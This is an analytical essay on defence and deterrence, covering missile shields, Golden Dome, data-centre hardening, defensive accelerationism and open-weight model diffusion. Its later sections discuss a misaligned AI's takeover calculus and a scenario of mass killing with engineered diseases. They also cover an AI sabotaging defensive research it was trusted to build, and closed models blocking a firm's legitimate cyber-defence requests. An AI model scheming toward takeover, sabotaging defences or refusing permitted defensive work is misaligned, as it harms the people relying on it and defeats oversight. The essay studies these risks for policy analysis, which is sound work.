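Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of defence. Jervis counts hardened missile silos as purely defensive, because they protect the ability to retaliate and don't make a first strike easier. He counts city defences, both interceptors and shelters, as mainly offensive, because a state that can protect its population from retaliation is freer to attack.

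A missile shield that is weak by itself can be much more useful after its owner strikes first. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 80 per cent of those fired. If the rival attacks first, 200 warheads get through, and the shield has saved very little. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 950 warheads on the ground, the rival can fire only 50, and 10 get through.

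The contrast is sharper for real shields because they have a limited number of interceptors. A shield that can stop at most 40 warheads is nearly worthless against 1,000, but against 50 it does as well as the 80 per cent shield.

| Warheads that get through | The rival fires first, with 1,000 | The rival retaliates with 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,000 | 50 |
| Shield that stops 80% | 200 | 10 |
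| Shield that stops up to 40 | 960 | 10 |

Ten warheads could still destroy ten cities, so few leaders would attack on these terms in peacetime. But the rival's planners can't rely on that. If they think they need 50 warheads to get through the 80 per cent shield, 250 must survive a first strike instead of 50. They could build 5,000 warheads and lose the same share, hide a quarter of the existing 1,000, or plan to fire everything at the first warning, which would get 200 through. The last option is the cheapest, but it means a false alarm could start a war.

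The two sides may also judge the same shield differently. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, told Americans that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case". If the shield's owner expects it to stop half of the 50 surviving warheads, 25 would get through. If the rival fears that it will stop nine in ten, only 5 would. Both estimates are cautious, but the rival's leads it to arm against a more effective shield than the owner believes it has.

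### From McNamara's speech to the ABM Treaty

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary when the Soviet Union began to deploy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, had privately estimated the danger of the United States doing the same. If the United States built a $10 billion system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. He concluded that the Soviet Union would have to respond by restoring its ability to kill about 80 million Americans. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he predicted that after the Soviet response an American shield would neither lower the risk of an attack nor meaningfully reduce the damage.

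He made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) calls Kosygin "bemused". Kosygin had said publicly earlier that year that defensive systems save lives and don't cause arms races.

In September McNamara made the argument in public, in his San Francisco speech. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. To keep the damage below that level, a Soviet shield would have had to stop about 82 per cent of the weapons on alert. He described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which a heavy American shield would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to cancel it out. Yet he also announced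 a lighter system to defend against China, as the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967* records.

Americans disagreed about the lighter system, called Sentinel. TIME's *The Missing Card* quoted an expert at RAND who thought it sound diplomacy because it gave the United States something to bargain with. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, feared a thick defence would start a new arms spiral but hoped a thin one would lead to negotiations. Former Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed even the thin system because he expected it to force another round of arms building, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a system designed mainly to protect missile silos, the kind Jervis considers defensive.

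The ABM Treaty followed in 1972. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and soon closed the site. Supporters of the bargaining argument can point out that the talks succeeded only after both sides had systems to give up, though McNamara's supporters can reply that both governments had come to accept his reasoning.

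### Reagan's shield and the shelter disputes

President Reagan challenged that reasoning in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze proposed three conditions for deploying it. The shield had to work, survive an attack on itself, and cost less to enlarge than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. The last condition turns Jervis's dollar comparison into a rule for policy.

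No SDI design met these conditions, and the programme faded after the Cold War. The conditions concern a shield facing a full attack, but a shield that fails all of them could still stop much of a weakened retaliation, so meeting Nitze's standard would not by itself have reassured Moscow.

Shelters and evacuation don't stop warheads, but they reduce the number of people each one kills. In the late 1970s some American analysts, including the historian Richard Pipes, cited the Soviet civil defence programme as evidence that Moscow thought it could survive and win a nuclear war. The CIA disagreed in 1978, concluding that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to risk one. A few years later the Reagan administration proposed evacuating American cities in a crisis. Opponents said the plan made nuclear war seem survivable, and that the Soviet Union might interpret an evacuation as the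 start of an attack. Many local governments refused to take part.

Finland, Sweden and Switzerland built far more shelter space per person than the United States, and nobody accused them of planning a nuclear war. None of them has nuclear weapons, so their shelters couldn't have been meant to protect them from retaliation for their own first strike.

### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of enemy, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge of it, Michael Guetlein, described a more modest plan. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue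 state. A second stage would add new technology by 2035.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a shield that matches Trump's order. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, over 60 per cent of that sum would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only 10 targets at once. The orbital layer would therefore cost more than $70 billion for each target it could engage simultaneously. A rival can add a missile for a tiny fraction of that, so this part of the shield would fail Nitze's cost test.

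The programme may not get that far. By April 2026 Congress had provided about $23 billion, and El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* calls funding the biggest risk to the timetable. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition to build the orbital interceptors. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they cost too much, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January doubt the programme is necessary.

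War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that even an ineffective missile shield can be dangerous, because other states prepare for what it might become. They could add warheads, build weapons that evade the shield, or develop ways to attack its satellites. In May, Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability, according to Soha's *Vì sao Nga*. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, asks whether worried states might automate their retaliation.

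The first stage is less alarming in principle, because a defence against a surprise attack on the president protects the ability to order retaliation, much as a silo protects a missile. But the same interceptors could help to stop a "ragged retaliation", the scattered shots of a state that has already lost most of its weapons. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* lists ragged retaliation among the smaller attacks that some experts want a shield to stop. Moscow and Beijing can't tell from the hardware which purpose Washington has in mind.

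Some evidence suggests that American restraint would do little to reassure Russia or China. *Risks of Racing* (Tiedens, 2026) finds that their perceptions of threat are "relatively inelastic" because they depend on domestic factors and long-standing distrust. If so, critics of Golden Dome overestimate both how much it provokes rivals and how much cancelling it would reassure them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the Congressional Budget Office calls the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how an adversary sees the shield and responds to it.

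### Judging defences against AI

These disputes suggest that a rival would want to know whether a defence against AI weakens the rival's ability to retaliate, whether the same tool can be used to attack, whether the leading state has it, and whether it arrives suddenly.

| Measure | Weakens the rival's retaliation? | Can the same tool attack? | Worse if the leader has it? | Sudden? | Likely effect |
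|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Hardly | No | A little | No | Reassuring |
| Patched power grid | Only retaliation by hacking | The patch no, the flaw-finder yes | Yes | Usually not | Mostly reassuring |
| Secret stockpile of software flaws | Possibly, if it can disable command networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Provocative |
| Hardened data centres | Protects AI that could attack | The building no, the AI inside yes | Yes | No, construction is visible | Disputed |

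Air filters do nothing against missiles or hackers, and nearly every state has promised not to use biological weapons, so filters don't weaken any retaliation that a rival could openly justify. The rival can also install its own. The remaining worry is that a state with filtered air and a secret vaccine could release a disease with less risk to itself, but the vaccine would be the cause for alarm, not the filters.

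It is less clear whether patching a power grid reassures a rival or provokes it. A leading state that no longer feared a blackout could use its own cyberweapons more freely, and a rival without nuclear weapons may have few ways to retaliate other than attacking the grid. A nuclear-armed rival loses much less, because the patch doesn't affect its missiles. The leading state can reduce the rival's fear by publishing its patches, which also protect the rival's grid if both use the same software.

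Using AI to find software flaws raises a problem similar to one in submarine warfare. Jervis notes that a peaceful state could give up research on hunting submarines to reassure its rival, but might need that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. Likewise, a country can't repair its software without looking for flaws, and the search looks the same whatever it intends to do with them. A state that reports and repairs the flaws it finds leaves a public record, but one that keeps them secret has a weapon that works only by surprise, and Jervis considers such weapons almost always offensive.

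It matters who has the defences, because a leading state can use its safety at home to coerce others. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid and would change their policies. The forts were defensive, but they made aggression elsewhere easier. A leading state with secure networks might similarly coerce a small country whose allies could no longer hit back. The follower's strong defences mostly limit what the leader can do, although the leader may still fear that a secure follower will threaten neighbouring countries.

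Timing matters even when both sides end up equally safe. In the shield example, the shield raises the number of surviving warheads the rival needs from 50 to 250. If the rival can hide 40 more each year, it needs five years to catch up. It can keep pace with a shield that improves steadily over ten years, but one that appears within a year leaves it exposed for four. During those years it might be tempted to attack the shield. AI could make software defences much faster to put in place, so a leader about to patch its whole country within weeks would do well to offer the patches to its rival first.

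### Hardened data centres

Hardening data centres protects them from sabotage. Mazarr wants AI infrastructure hardened so that nobody can gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on data centres remaining vulnerable, so that the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking AI dominance.

An invented example shows that each side has a point. Suppose a project depends on one data centre, which saboteurs have an 80 per cent chance of disabling. If the state spreads the work over five sites, any two of which could finish it, the saboteurs must disable at least four. With the same 80 per cent chance at each site, they succeed 74 per cent of the time. If hardening also cuts their chance at each site to 40 per cent, they succeed only 9 per cent of the time. A rival would not start a crisis for a 9 per cent chance of success, so hardening has removed the temptation to strike first.

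Dispersing and hardening data centres also makes the bid worthwhile despite the threat of sabotage. In the earlier worked example, a state with no other use for AI had a 30 per cent chance of gaining a lead. The lead was worth 50 to it if its targets had weak defences, and the bid cost 10. If rivals were certain to sabotage its single data centre, its chance would fall to 6 per cent and the bid would be worth only 3, less than it cost. After dispersal and hardening, the chance is about 27 per cent and the bid is worth nearly 14, so the state goes ahead.

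Good defences in the target countries change this result. They make an AI lead useless for coercion, so a bid for dominance is pointless whether or not data centres are hardened. Hardening data centres is therefore less risky where societies are well defended. However, the example leaves out growth, which would make a bid attractive whatever the targets did. It also leaves out the possibility that a project escapes its owner's control, in which case a hardened site would make it harder to stop from outside.

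Hardening may be most dangerous while it is under way. A rival that sees bunkers going up knows that its chance of a successful strike will soon fall from 80 per cent to 9 per cent, and if it fears the project enough, it has a reason to attack now. Building slowly and admitting inspectors would reduce this danger. Inspections could also make up for some of the rival's lost ability to strike, since a hardened site can still be inspected. But neither government has agreed to inspections, and inspectors might learn enough to help a thief.

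### What kept the Cold War stable

The dispute over data centres depends partly on how one reads the Cold War. On one reading, leaders avoided nuclear war because they knew it would destroy their own cities, and neither side had to match every weapon the other built. Jervis observes that deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than 1 per cent of its national output. On this reading, the ABM Treaty protected the peace by keeping cities exposed.

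Another reading is that protecting weapons made the Cold War safer. In the 1950s both sides relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, which gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this. Silos and submarines later removed that advantage. Mazarr relies on this history, although he concedes that both superpowers showed interest in weapons suited to a first strike.

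These two readings are compatible, since a state could protect its missiles and leave its cities exposed. A third reading is that cities did not need to be left exposed. Reagan and his supporters thought it wrong for peace to depend on a threat to kill millions, and a shield might at least stop a missile launched by accident. They could also point out that both sides added thousands of warheads after the ABM Treaty, so giving up defences had not ended the arms race. Defenders of the treaty reply that the race would have been worse with shields, though nobody can test this.

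The record since 2002 is mixed too. The United States and Russia agreed lower limits on their arsenals in 2010, eight years after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new weapons as a direct response to the American withdrawal and missile defences, and the limits lapsed in February 2026. Russia's reaction took years to show, so a few calm years after a state deploys a defence are weak evidence that it has reassured its rivals.

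In Cold War terms, a data centre resembles both a missile, because it can run cyberattacks, and a city, because hospitals and banks depend on it. If the missile comparison is right, hardening calms both sides. But unlike a missile in a silo, a protected data centre could keep producing better AI until its owner no longer needed to fear retaliation. The case for leaving the largest training sites exposed is therefore strongest if AI progress could be sudden. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, leaving them exposed mostly invites attacks. In either case, a state has good reason to protect the smaller sites that keep its water, hospitals and payments running, and doing so gives a rival little reason for fear.

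## Defensive accelerationism and deterrence

A state that publishes its patches, or lets a rival copy its air filters, gives that rival less to fear. A government that cares only about deterring attacks on itself has no general reason to share such defences. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, offers a reason to share them. He wants engineers to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten, and to spread them widely instead of leaving them with one government or company.

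### What d/acc means

Buterin introduced the name "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in reply to the "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general. He agrees with them that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, but thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, where "differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others.

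He sorts defensive technologies into four classes:

- **Physical defence** includes missile interceptors, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated kind. He expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and radiation.
- **Biological defence** covers clean air, early detection and fast vaccines.
- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet.
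- **Information defence** deals with harder cases, such as misleading posts. His favourite example is Community Notes on Twitter, which displays the corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

Buterin includes decentralisation in the programme because he thinks easy defence makes free government possible. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent while leaving most power with its cantons. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then turn on them. In *d/acc* (2025), he considers what happens if people drop one part of the programme. If they spread technology without favouring defence, they risk a catastrophe, or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. If they pursue defence through central control, those in control can become the danger. If they try to slow all technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

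### Older and neighbouring ideas

Buterin describes d/acc as a "re-branding" of differential technological development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators.

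Sandberg, one of those colleagues, explains the approach in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. He distinguishes technologies that make a risky one safer, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, from those that reduce its harm without changing the technology itself, such as seat belts, and from substitutes, such as solar power for coal. He expects the approach to work best when a technology's effects are direct and easy to judge. One willing funder is then enough, even if all the others decline. He expects it to work badly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and in contests that people see as zero-sum. A race between states for AI dominance has both problems, so the principle is easier to apply to air filters than to AI models.

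Sandberg also cites a precedent from China's Warring States era, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of siege defence and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. He doubts, though, that teaching siege defence could abolish war.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and examines how a society can reduce the harm they cause. Society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding, or repair the damage. For example, a company worried about fraudulent emails might hide its staff's contact details, train them to spot fakes, and keep misleading documents on its servers in case a thief gets in. The paper counts both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment as ways to make harmful uses less likely. *Societal Capacity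 Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on this work with a method for measuring a society's resilience to advanced AI.

| Idea | What it tries to change | Who should have the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technology development | The order in which technologies arrive | Left open |
| Societal adaptation | The harm done by AI that already exists | Society as a whole |
| d/acc | The balance between attack and defence, and the concentration of power | Everyone |
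| Deterrence by resilience | What a rival expects to gain | At least the defending state |

Adaptation is the closest of the three to denying the payoff of an AI lead, because it too leaves the other side's AI alone.

### One state's safety or everyone's

D/acc and deterrence by resilience use largely the same tools, such as clean-air programmes and hand-operated water pumps, but their aims differ. Buterin wants a world that nobody can dominate, including the government that pays for the defences. He objects that enthusiasm for American military technology depends on believing that the United States will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. A deterrence strategy, by contrast, succeeds if rivals can't coerce the state that adopts it, even if that state remains free to coerce others.

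Defensive accelerationism and deterrence can lead a government to different decisions about what to share. If its scientists found a way to design vaccines within weeks, Buterin would have them publish open-source instructions that hospitals anywhere could follow. A strategist concerned only with deterrence might keep the method secret and trade doses for concessions. Both policies protect the country from its rivals, but only publication also protects neighbouring countries from that country.

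Publishing a defensive design can also help deterrence, because a rival can test the design for itself rather than trust claims that it works. If the rival adopts the defence, it has less reason to seek an AI lead out of fear. But the publisher gives up bargaining power and pays for a benefit that other countries receive free, so each government would rather another one paid.

### Paying for defences that nobody owns

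Companies have the same difficulty, since a firm that gives away its vaccine recipe has little left to sell. Buterin therefore wants better ways to fund public goods. Much of the early money came from a 2021 windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu coin, which financed two organisations. CryptoRelief began with India's Covid crisis and went on to support medical research there. Balvi funds riskier projects against airborne disease and requires them to be open source. By late 2023 it had supported research on germicidal ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring, cheap tests, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics.

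Choosing which projects to fund is hard because few people can say what a piece of software is worth to humanity. In Buterin's newer method, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much. Each juror makes a small random sample of these comparisons, and competing AI models estimate the rest. The method uses the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. Buterin hopes this will direct money to obscure but essential software, which loses out when projects have to campaign for votes.

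In January 2025 Buterin pointed to progress on open-source vaccines, to governments and social networks using zero-knowledge proofs for identity checks, and to a conference day that brought the different fields together. He conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary. Two of the larger defensive efforts of 2026, Britain's biosecurity centres and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, strengthen defence but are not decentralised, since a government runs the first and a company decides who may join the second. Decentralised funding has so far produced mainly research and early products, which a government could not yet count on to blunt a rival's threats.

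Liability law might achieve more for less money. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. A water company would then have its own reason to secure its pumps, and its insurer would probably have one too.

### Must capable AI spread?

Advocates of d/acc and of keeping AI out of dangerous hands disagree mainly about an argument with four premises:

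1. Defence holds only if the defenders' AI is not far behind the attackers'.
2. Defenders can keep up only if capable AI spreads beyond the few companies and states that build it.
3. AI that spreads also reaches people who want to attack.
4. Defenders gain more from the spread than attackers do.

Buterin's case for keeping up responds to a scenario in which one AI takes over the world by 2030 while everyone else stands still. *My response to AI 2027* argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair objection to the scenario, but it is less reassuring for a country that has neither the second-best AI nor the factories. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that keeping up would be enough, because many viruses still have no cure and utilities are slow to patch their software.

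Developers can spread AI without publishing model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists and other researchers use dangerous capabilities once the provider had checked who they were. But the provider can refuse or respond too slowly. During a cyberattack in 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked closed frontier models for help, and their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, according to an analysis by the firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, and a vetting scheme set up in advance might have prevented it, but a foreign government could not be sure of passing the vetting.

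Publishing a model's weights removes the gatekeeper, but it is irreversible, and users can strip out the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They don't expect to keep models from a rival superpower. They think doing so would take years of extreme effort and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies rely on. Their restrictions are meant to stop terrorists and small rogue states, whereas Buterin wants to spread technology to guard against a would-be hegemon. The two policies conflict because terrorists could download the same weights as a middle power that fears domination.

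Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Finding and stopping every attacker requires someone powerful enough to watch everybody. Rival states would not accept such a watcher, and a powerful AI might seize the surveillance system for itself. Protecting potential victims also works against attackers whom nobody has identified. Bernardi and colleagues add that the number of potential attackers grows as training gets cheaper, which makes it harder to stop them all. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth as much.

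Both camps hold more moderate positions than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that restrictions won't last, and value them for giving governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Buterin favours slowing the riskiest AI, and denies that accelerating frontier AI is good just because the developer publishes it. The two camps still disagree about which models to hold back and for how long.

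The answer probably differs by field. In software, a defender with an open model can find and repair its own flaws, as Hugging Face's experience suggests, but operators of old industrial equipment would benefit less. In biology, a model with a virologist's skills does little for an ordinary hospital, while a single misuse could harm people everywhere. It makes sense to withhold that capability at least until clean air, detection and rapid vaccines are in place.

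### How far open models trail

Several estimates bear on whether defenders can keep up by using open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into one index and measures how long open models take to match the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, does the same for hacking and security skills. Mozilla bases its estimate on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the lag in days for individual models.

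| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | May | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| Barry, cyber ability | October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | December | 177 days |

The gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that it is slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

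An open model also helps defenders only if they, or someone acting for them, can run it. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. The best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, while the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points behind and the best for a single chip was 23 behind. A national government could run the large model for its hospitals and water companies, but a small utility could not run it alone.

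Supply is the other weakness. RedMonk finds that nearly all of the largest and best open models come from China, whose government supports their developers partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Developers are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, and Meta has moved from open models to a closed one. Most countries that rely on open models therefore depend on China, which is one of the two states best placed to seek a decisive lead and could stop the next release.

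A lag of four months is tolerable at today's pace. But if only the leader had AI that sped up research tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, open models four months behind would be missing the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's pace. Diffusion can therefore counter a leader who moves somewhat faster than everyone else, but not one who has already begun to pull away.

### Racing to dominate in the name of defence

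Some people are tempted to conclude from that possibility that winning is the safest defence. Buterin cites Leopold Aschenbrenner as the best-known example. In Buterin's summary of Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits on its computing power.

A state might follow such a plan sincerely, racing for the best AI only because it wants to be safe. It hardens its power grid, filters its air, keeps the designs of these defences secret and promises to protect everyone once it has won. Its defences remove the rival's hope of coercing it but, as in the earlier worked example, the rival may still try to take the lead out of fear. If the state published its defences and the rival adopted them, that fear would shrink, and the rival might stay out of the race.

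A sincere state would lose very little by publishing, since it would mainly give up a chance to coerce others, which it never wanted. A state's refusal to share would therefore be some evidence of other aims, but not proof, because a sincere state might fear that a safer rival would bully its neighbours, or that a tool for finding software flaws would be turned against it. It could address the second worry by sharing patches and filters but not the flaw-finding tool.

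Even a government that sincerely intends to use an AI monopoly well can't bind the successors who would inherit it. In nine polls, Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The polls covered companies, governments and international bodies. Most respondents chose to wait in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven. His followers don't represent the world's voters, but the results should make a state less confident that others would be grateful for its benevolent monopoly.

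The strongest argument for racing is that the rival may not stop. If growth alone made its bid worthwhile, it would go ahead whatever anyone published, and a state that had held back could fall behind. Universal defences would still limit what the rival could do with its lead, if they were in place in time. In case they are not, Buterin suggests limits that apply equally to everyone. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them not tied to any military, all sign an approval each week. Each approval would have to cover every machine, so no government could exempt its own. By withholding their signatures, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two while people prepared.

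This would limit the AI projects themselves, so, like other arms control, it would require agreement between rivals. The leading state would have to accept a switch that also removes its own lead. Buterin expects the strongest resistance from armed forces and the companies close to them. He considers these groups the main source of danger and thinks a treaty exempting them could make the world less safe.

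## Resilience as protection against misaligned AI

Buterin also wants his defences to work against misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An air filter traps a germ whether a government or an AI released it, and a hospital with good backups can restore its records no matter who or what wiped them. A country that prepares for a rival's AI lead therefore gains some protection against AI that escapes control, including its own.

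This overlap can decide whether a defence is worth its cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme costs 1 and would prevent damage worth 40 in an attack. If a hostile state has a 2 per cent chance of attacking, the programme saves 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs. If a misaligned AI adds a further 1 per cent chance, the average saving rises to 1.2, which is more than it costs. So a government that thinks both dangers are unlikely may still have good reason to prepare.

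Much official advice on AI-assisted hacking applies regardless of who the attacker is. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, for example, recommends installing patches quickly, replacing or isolating old systems, and planning for incidents.

### What changes when the attacker is an AI

Unlike a rival state's hackers and soldiers, a misaligned AI may already be inside the society it attacks, because banks, ministries and power companies use it every day. Dividing a network into separate parts still helps, since an AI with access to a hospital's booking system can't necessarily reach its ventilators. But keeping out foreign software does nothing against a domestic model.

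The AI may also have built the defences or be running them. No government would let a rival build its defences, but it might let an AI it trusted write patches, design vaccines and watch for intruders. That AI would know where the defences were weak and could add weaknesses of its own.

Threats of retaliation are also less reliable against an AI than against a government. A government has cities to protect, and its leaders usually want to stay alive and in office. An AI has no population, and copies of it may run in several countries, so destroying one data centre might not stop it and would harm the centre's other users. Retaliation works only if the AI wants to avoid something that people can impose on it. Defences such as hand-operated valves can block an attack whatever the AI wants, but they deter it from attacking only if it estimates its chances of success and prefers what it already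 has to a gamble.

### Would likely failure deter an AI?

Buterin thinks defensive resilience would often protect against a misaligned AI. He argues this in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, the United States puts beating China ahead of safety. A misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

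In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that defences barely improve in the AI 2027 scenario even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that with better defences, the AI's biological attack would no longer produce a clean victory, although such a war would still be extremely dangerous for people. A high chance of even partial failure should be enough to deter the AI, because attacking would risk the powerful position it already held. Buterin leaves aside how soon such a powerful AI might arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default.

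The argument still depends on the three preconditions for all of Buterin's defences: local security forces that the attacker doesn't control, systems it can't hack all at once, and a public it hasn't persuaded not to defend itself. Buterin thinks the first may or may not hold, because governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the American company Palantir, or might combine local and open-source technology. For the second, he wants better software and critical hardware whose manufacturing outsiders can verify.

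How likely a takeover attempt must be to fail before an AI is better off not trying depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, its present position is worth P, and a failed attack leaves it with L. An attack that fails with probability f is worth 100 × (1 − f) + L × f on average. The AI does better by holding back if f is greater than (100 − P)/(100 − L).

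| Situation (invented figures) | P | L | Chance of failure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong position, and failure costs everything | 60 | 0 | Over 40% |
| Strong position, and the AI can fight on after a failure | 60 | 50 | Over 80% |
| Developers are about to replace the AI | 5 | 0 | Over 95% |

The middle row resembles an objection that Kokotajlo (2025) makes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's essay. He agrees that defences might prevent a sudden total victory, but doubts that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hackers, he argues, France would still have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. An AI that expected to win eventually would lose much less from a failed first strike.

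The bottom row is a problem for Buterin because an AI that expects its developers to shut it down has little reason for caution. People could try to raise P by offering the AI something in return for cooperating. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thinks humans have an advantage because they can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to uphold. An AI that gained little from extra resources might also accept a modest offer. In the example, a deal that raised P from 60 to 80 would cut the chance of failure needed to deter the AI from 40 to 20 per cent. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, favours trying such deals but doubts that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources. Thane Ruthenis argued that a superintelligence could break any deal once it no longer needed people, because they could not enforce the terms or check that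 it was complying.

### Who would build the defences?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic difficulty in the same discussion. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they produce the defensive technologies. If one of those technologies would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

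Kokotajlo applies the same point to Buterin's idea of a personal AI that protects its user from manipulation. In the race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy assistant to give people.

Davidson replied that an AI would find it hard to sabotage defensive research without giving itself away. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the developers could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo expects an AI to fund showy defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He thinks some employees would be suspicious but would struggle to convince their colleagues, because an AI that merely had different priorities would look much the same. He accepted Finnveden's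 point that the outcome could differ if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

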